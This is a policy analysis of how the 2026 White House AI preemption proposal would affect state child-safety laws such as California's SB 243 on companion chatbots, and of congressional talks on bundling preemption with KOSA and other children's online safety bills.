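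### A ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material

The White House's own example largely settles that states would keep their bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Idaho has such a ban, and its attorney general, Raúl Labrador, said it had already led to a felony conviction, according to The Spokesman-Review. A state that extended its general CSAM statute to AI images would clearly keep that law. The proposal's text does not settle whether a state could keep a separate statute that covers only AI images, though overriding one would defeat the example's evident purpose.

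State laws have less protection when they regulate the company that supplies the tool. Minnesota's nudification law makes the supplier liable, and a company could argue that this penalises a developer for what its users do. The state could reply that it is punishing the company's own decision to offer the function. Carson writes that states could still forbid people to share CSAM, but could not examine a model before release to make sure its training data contained none. Such an inspection would probably count as regulating development.

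### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Rogers, 2026). The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it may be unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot qualifies.

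Some of the duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The chatbot may engage with users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

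When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

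Whether the proposal would keep SB 243 depends mostly on the words "generally applicable". On a narrow reading, SB 243 is not generally applicable because it binds only chatbot operators. On a generous reading, it is at least partly a "particular" law to protect children. Its suicide protocol also covers adults, so California would have to argue that a measure prompted largely by harm to teenagers still counts as child protection.

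If SB 243 is not protected, its survival depends on whether it imposes an undue burden. A company could argue that people can lawfully talk to a friend for three hours, and no state requires the friend to suggest a break. California could answer that the reminder costs almost nothing to provide. The enacted law is also less demanding than an earlier version, which required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. The other two limits matter less because SB 243 regulates a service already on offer and holds the operator responsible for its own failures.

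Congress might also displace SB 243 by requiring features against self-harm, as the White House asked. California could keep stricter requirements if the federal rule set only a minimum, but not if it also set a maximum. The White House's call for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", suggests a maximum. That would also affect other states. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists nine that enacted laws on minors and AI companions during the year, including Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Georgia.

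### A duty to publish child-protection plans

Utah's HB 286 would have made developers of advanced models publish such plans. A Tennessee bill, HB 1898, proposed a similar requirement just as the recommendations came out. It required large chatbot providers to publish how they assess risks to children, and developers of the most advanced models to publish public-safety plans.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, applied the new document to the bill's Senate companion on 23 March. It argued that the developers' plans were "squarely AI development regulation", and that the chatbot providers' plans failed because they were "AI-specific mandates" on companies above a certain size and so not laws of general applicability. CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026), a letter from another technology trade association, objected that the bill imposed design requirements on models before deployment,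 whereas companies usually build child-safety features into the finished product.

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, took the opposite view. He told a state advisory council that the Tennessee bill fit the administration's carve-outs because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He also said that the bill's sponsors had incorporated feedback from a White House review. If so, the White House was willing to help revise a bill of this kind in Tennessee after calling Utah's unfixable, but that would not show that it wanted Congress to preserve such laws. CCIA noted that the Tennessee bill would lapse once Congress enacted a federal AI framework.

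This case depends on what "regulate" means in the ban on regulating development, which is unclear. Doris reasonably argues that publishing a plan is different from obeying a design rule. But a law that also makes a developer follow its published plan, as Utah's bill did, comes much closer to controlling development. A law that requires a plan only for a deployed chatbot has a better chance of being kept, though it must still count as "generally applicable". The Tennessee bill passed the state House in April and died that month (BillTrack50, 2026).

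### A product-liability suit

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* relied largely on ordinary state law, including claims that the product was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn users of its dangers. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the design claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the recommendations could affect only later, similar suits.

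Product liability law is generally applicable, covering products from cars to toasters, so the clause on state police powers should protect these suits. However, the clause refers to states' power to "enforce" their laws, and Garcia was a private person seeking damages, which leaves some doubt. The limit on liability for third parties should not matter in a case like hers, because she blamed the company for its own chatbot's behaviour and no third party had broken the law. It could matter if one company built the model and another ran the companion app. The developer would then argue that the app company was the wrongdoer, and the family would reply that the model itself was defective and that damages are compensation, not a penalty.

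The ban on regulating development could do more damage to these suits. A finding that a chatbot's design is defective puts pressure on its maker to change it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred injury suits based on state common law. A federal AI statute with similarly broad wording might have the same effect, unless Congress expressly preserved such suits.

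State laws that adapt product liability suits to AI are more vulnerable to federal preemption. Kraus cites a California law that stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because that law applies only to AI, Congress could override it without changing the rest of product liability law. The advice to Congress against "open-ended liability" is about creating new claims, not abolishing existing ones. NetChoice seems to have assumed that the suits would continue, because it objected that plaintiffs could use Tennessee's child-safety plans as evidence.

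### Reactions in March 2026

Groups concerned with children were divided over the proposal. Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) accepted a federal floor but wanted states to remain free to build on it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) called reducing the risks to minors a "squishy standard" and said nobody should believe the promised exemptions, given reports of Sacks's pressure on Utah. *Parents First in AI*, by the conservative parents' group Moms for Liberty, welcomed the proposal's emphasis on parental authority. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation was less supportive and told The Daily Signal that states were the "first and best line of defense against Big Tech".

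Legislators in the states with the leading AI laws also criticized the framework, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Republican legislators had already defended state action on deepfakes and manipulative design in a 3 March letter to Trump, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Many laws on those subjects would be AI-specific, so the narrow reading would leave them open to preemption.

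Industry groups were much happier with the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) applauds the prospect of a single framework. NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide* calls the framework a positive step but warns that age checks requiring identity documents could violate free speech and endanger privacy.

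*The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the best defence of the narrower wording. It argues that age verification is among the hardest rules to run state by state, so a national system could improve parental controls everywhere and simplify enforcement. That is a good argument for a federal rule on age checks, but a much weaker one for removing California's suicide protocol.

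Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a socially conservative group, read the document as a promise of age verification, although parental attestation is much weaker. Sacks reposted Schweppe's endorsement. Schweppe made his continued support conditional on the final package including age verification for pornography sites and app stores, and some protection for children who use chatbots.

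## The case for and against passing preemption with children's online safety bills

An exemption leaves state child-safety laws in force without requiring a concession in return. Bundling is a trade in which Congress overrides some state AI laws and passes new federal protections for children in the same bill or political deal. The order does not prevent this trade, because its exemption does not bind Congress.

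### From the 2025 defence bill to Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn made an early version of the argument for passing preemption with children's online safety bills in mid-2025, when she abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz because Congress had not passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). She supported preemption itself and, according to her office, told a CNBC conference that year that a federal preemption standard was "imperative".

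In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported in November that Republicans were promoting preemption again, and child-safety groups fought to keep it out of the defence bill. On 5 December a coalition of these groups, which wanted federal protections without accepting preemption in return, wrote to Trump. In the letter, reproduced in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), they asked him to first seek a federal standard on AI and child safety that "does not tie the hands of states".

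Some children's bills already had their own preemption clauses. NCOSE (2025) warned on 10 December that 11 House bills, due for subcommittee votes the next day, would undermine existing state protections.

Blackburn released a full draft on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its recommendations. She called it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and said it would create "one federal rulebook for AI". According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft included KOSA and would place a separate duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also set child-protection requirements for chatbot companies and let state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective AI systems.

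The draft would have overridden less state law than the phrase "one federal rulebook" suggests. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told the IAPP in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the draft's general preemption clause preserves "generally applicable" state AI laws. She expected state rules on bias audits and automated decisions to survive. Her reading is much broader than the narrow reading of the same words in the White House proposal, under which a law written for AI would not count as "generally applicable."

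*This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) described Blackburn's draft as setting a minimum standard for child safety that states could exceed, and the White House framework as setting a maximum. Blackburn said Trump had asked her to write the bill. She named two conditions for her support: the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act, a bill on companion chatbots.

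### The June 2026 package

In June the White House offered to back several technology bills if Congress preempted some state AI laws. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* first reported the talks, which Blackburn led for the Senate. Her office said the package would include the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two sources who said the age-verification part was the App Store Accountability Act. Child-safety groups wanted to add the GUARD Act and the SCREEN Act.

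| Bill | Main requirement | In the June package? |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA (Senate version) | Online platforms must take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent listed harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act | Creates a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness, and makes platforms take down unauthorised AI replicas | Yes |
| App Store Accountability Act | App stores must verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or a major update | Yes |
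| GUARD Act | Companion chatbots must verify every user's age | No |
| SCREEN Act | Pornography websites must verify users' ages | No |

White House officials described the plan to four advocacy groups, including NCOSE and the American Principles Project. Sources told Mitchell that two of the officials' five points concerned preemption. Under these points, Congress would override state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the app-store bill, as well as a much broader set of child-safety laws, including all state age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and that the White House had no position on the proposals. But under the order, issued six months earlier, Sacks and Kratsios were not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety. Kratsios was one of the officials who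 presented these points.

The talks soon slowed. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that White House factions disagreed over how much state law to preempt, and that advocacy groups were uncomfortable with preempting any of it.

### Congress acts on children's safety without preemption

On 29 June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, had moved an earlier version through committee in March without Democratic votes. He then negotiated a compromise with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. The compromise left out AI preemption, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). It required chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

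The compromise also replaced KOSA's duty of care with a requirement that platforms maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drugs. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) notes that the Senate's list also includes eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote KOSA with Blackburn, had urged the House to stop the bill.

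Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promised parents in May that he would take up children's safety bills. The Washington Times (2026) noted that he did not say whether he would package them together. On 21 July he said he intended to bring a children's bill with narrow AI preemption to a committee vote if Blackburn introduced one, adding "I would expect to support it." NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, called this a pivot. Cruz had previously fought for much broader preemption.

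The bill that reached his committee on 5 August had no such preemption. The committee approved KOSA by voice vote, with a substitute text from Blackburn. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026), from AASA, the school superintendents' association, noted that the day's package did not include preemption. Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) reported that the committee's leaders wanted a clean version of KOSA, so one senator withdrew an unrelated amendment.

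The committee also approved two bills on children's use of chatbots. Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental consent before a teenager opens an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. AI companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts in minors, and refer children at risk to crisis services. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can use what a child has told it. The SCREEN Act won a 15 to 13 party-line vote, but too few senators were present for it to count.

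Negotiators from the two chambers planned to seek a compromise in the autumn, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. But Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Blackburn told the committee the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version.

After the November election, senators looked again to the defence bill, this time as a way to pass children's measures. A package of amendments to the Senate's version contains a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, described the plan on 17 November and reported no demand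 for AI preemption in exchange. By early December Congress had enacted neither the June package nor KOSA.

### Whether either part could pass alone

Supporters of bundling can point out that preemption and child-safety legislation have each failed separately. Congress twice refused to pass preemption in 2025, and KOSA passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. Combining them might give each the votes it lacks. Axios considered Blackburn's support key to passing preemption because she had helped defeat the moratorium. She said that, in return, the White House had signalled support for the duty of care.

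The deal might also have weakened corporate opposition. Mitchell reported that Meta had dropped its objections to the package, partly because of preemption and partly because the app-store bill could shift some liability for children's safety to Apple and Google. One advocate who had worked on KOSA took this as a sign that the bill had become too weak. That doesn't necessarily follow, since Meta might have thought the app-store bill alone was worth a concession.

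But the votes of summer 2026 suggest that the children's bills depend on being paired with preemption much less than preemption depends on them. A two-thirds majority of the House voted for a children's package without AI preemption, and no senator on the Commerce Committee forced a recorded vote against KOSA. The chambers still disagree about the duty of care, and overriding state AI laws would not settle that unless White House support for the duty changed minds in the House. Daniel Cochrane, who had moved from the Heritage Foundation to the Institute for Family Studies, thought that KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest of Blackburn's draft.

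Adding preemption could also lose votes for the children's bills. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that many senators were worried about "not trampling state's rights". Democrats had less reason to hurry because they expected a stronger position after the election.

Congress could instead combine preemption with rules on AI itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years and requiring certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. Advocates of state regulation also objected to this proposal, but both parts of it concern AI, unlike most of the June package.

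### Whether federal protections would make up for lost state powers

The best argument for the trade is that a federal law would protect children in states that have done little. It could also replace state laws that fail in court. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) notes that courts often strike down state online safety laws for restricting speech. Children in states with no working law would gain from KOSA even if California had to give something up.

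That child, however, would mostly gain protection on social media. The Senate Commerce Committee lists social media, gaming, messaging and video streaming among the services KOSA would cover, but not chatbots. The NO FAKES Act deals with replicas of real people. An app-store check might stop a 13-year-old from downloading a companion chatbot without a parent's consent, but it would not govern what the chatbot said afterwards or apply to a child who used it through a website. As their supporters and critics describe them, none of the three bills contains an equivalent of California's suicide protocol under SB 243. If the deal also overrode state chatbot laws, as the White House suggested in its talking points, children could end up with more protection on social media such as Instagram but less on chatbot services such as Character.AI.

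Congress could fix this by adding chatbot rules. Blackburn's March draft had them, and the CHATBOT Act overlaps heavily with what California requires for minors. Cochrane proposed that preemption in any such deal should always match "whatever federal protections are provided by the legislation". He said the Institute for Family Studies would oppose a bill that preempted far more than it protected. The reported June package does not meet that standard, though a version with strong chatbot rules might.

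Even a well-matched package would be hard to update. Erin Houchin, a House Republican from Indiana who works on children's online safety, told Mitchell that states are "way more nimble" than the federal government in responding to parents. Speed matters more for chatbots than for most products because chatbots change quickly, and Congress has spent years on KOSA without enacting it.

### How much room subject-matter preemption would leave

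In response to fears that states would lose powers, Blackburn's office promised limited preemption. A spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Loesel (2026) explains in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* that Blackburn's office called this "subject-matter" preemption. Congress would override state laws only on the topics that the package covers. Colorado could still regulate AI in hiring, for example, and California could still require safety plans from frontier developers.

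This limit makes the package far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But the topics in the June package are children's safety, digital replicas and age checks. Preemption confined to those topics would mostly affect the child-safety laws that the order directed the White House to spare, and would leave alone many of the laws that the administration most dislikes. Loesel, who wants preemption, complained that the White House would be giving up a lot for something narrow and still undefined.

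The effect on states would also depend on whether the federal rules were a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind minors to take a break every four hours. California could keep its three-hour rule if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress could also choose to override only state laws that conflict with the federal one. California could then argue that a company can obey both laws by sending a reminder every three hours. The company could answer that Congress chose four hours as a deliberate compromise, and a court would have to decide.

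The March version of the KIDS Act took this third approach. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that the bill's language on conflicting state laws would invite technology companies to sue over child-protection laws, the Daily Signal reported. Texas legislators asked their senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, to back the Senate's KOSA instead because it combined a duty of care with "balanced preemption language", according to the Daily Signal's *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that parents who had lost children to online harms later asked the Commerce Committee to leave KOSA's protections for state laws unchanged. KOSA's supporters could lose those protections if the bill is bundled with broader preemption, since KOSA on its own is more protective of state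 laws than the White House's talking points were.

Guthrie's compromise with Pallone made the House bill a floor, which Houchin had also wanted. But a bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could still limit their power to enforce stronger protections, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, cited their concerns when she voted against it. Senator Maria Cantwell said social media companies could use the bill to get lawsuits thrown out, including suits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

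Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, argues that a federal floor, which states may exceed, leaves the patchwork of state laws in place, and prefers to override only the laws that conflict with federal rules. Blackburn's position has the same problem. She promised a single rulebook, but on any subject where states may add stricter rules, companies will still have to follow several.

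### Free-speech critics and the technology companies

Free-speech groups oppose the trade because they dislike the children's bills. Loesel, writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that platforms cannot know what "reasonable care" requires when the harms include anxiety and depression, so they would hide lawful posts or put them behind age checks to be safe. The app-store bill would make adults prove their age to download a weather app. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that officials enforcing KOSA could turn it against LGBTQ+ young people.

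Blackburn replied that the duty of care is about product design, and that courts had already found social media companies responsible for harming children. This is a fair answer for features such as endless scrolling, but less convincing for recommendation algorithms, where the design determines what people see.

The constitutional dispute also poses a risk to child-safety groups. If a court struck down the federal protections but left the preemption clause standing, children would have neither the new federal rules nor the old state ones. Congress could prevent this by specifying that preemption ends if the protections are struck down. Loesel thinks the GUARD Act is unlikely to take effect, given how courts have treated similar age-verification laws. But the recent record is mixed. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, and in July 2026 it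 left Texas's app-store law enforceable while challenges continued.

Technology companies split over the package according to what each stood to gain. Meta could accept it, but NetChoice called the Senate's approach a "disastrous censorship regime" and considered even the milder House bill unconstitutional. CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed KOSA and both chatbot bills before the August vote. The companies had little reason to accept any of these bills without preemption.

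### Conservative groups and the polls

The conservative groups the White House consulted wanted more than it was offering. NCOSE supported the Senate's KOSA, but its executive director, Haley McNamara, had called preempting state child-protection laws "an undeserved gift" to the industry. The American Principles Project had been friendlier to the White House in March, but the reported June package clearly met only one of the conditions the group set then, the one on app stores.

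Both sides cite polls. The coalition letter of December 2025 says that Americans opposed AI preemption by three to one in a survey by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov. The letter does not give the survey question or the percentages. A Cygnal poll for the American Principles Project found that 81% of Americans supported age verification for pornography sites and 83% supported it for app stores. A source told Mitchell that Democrats would therefore take a risk by opposing a package that included the SCREEN Act.

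Advocacy groups commissioned both surveys, and neither measured support for accepting preemption in exchange for federal children's safety rules. Someone who favours age checks and opposes preemption might accept or reject a bill that combined them. To measure support for the exchange, pollsters could ask people whether they would give up a specific state protection, such as California's suicide protocol, for KOSA.
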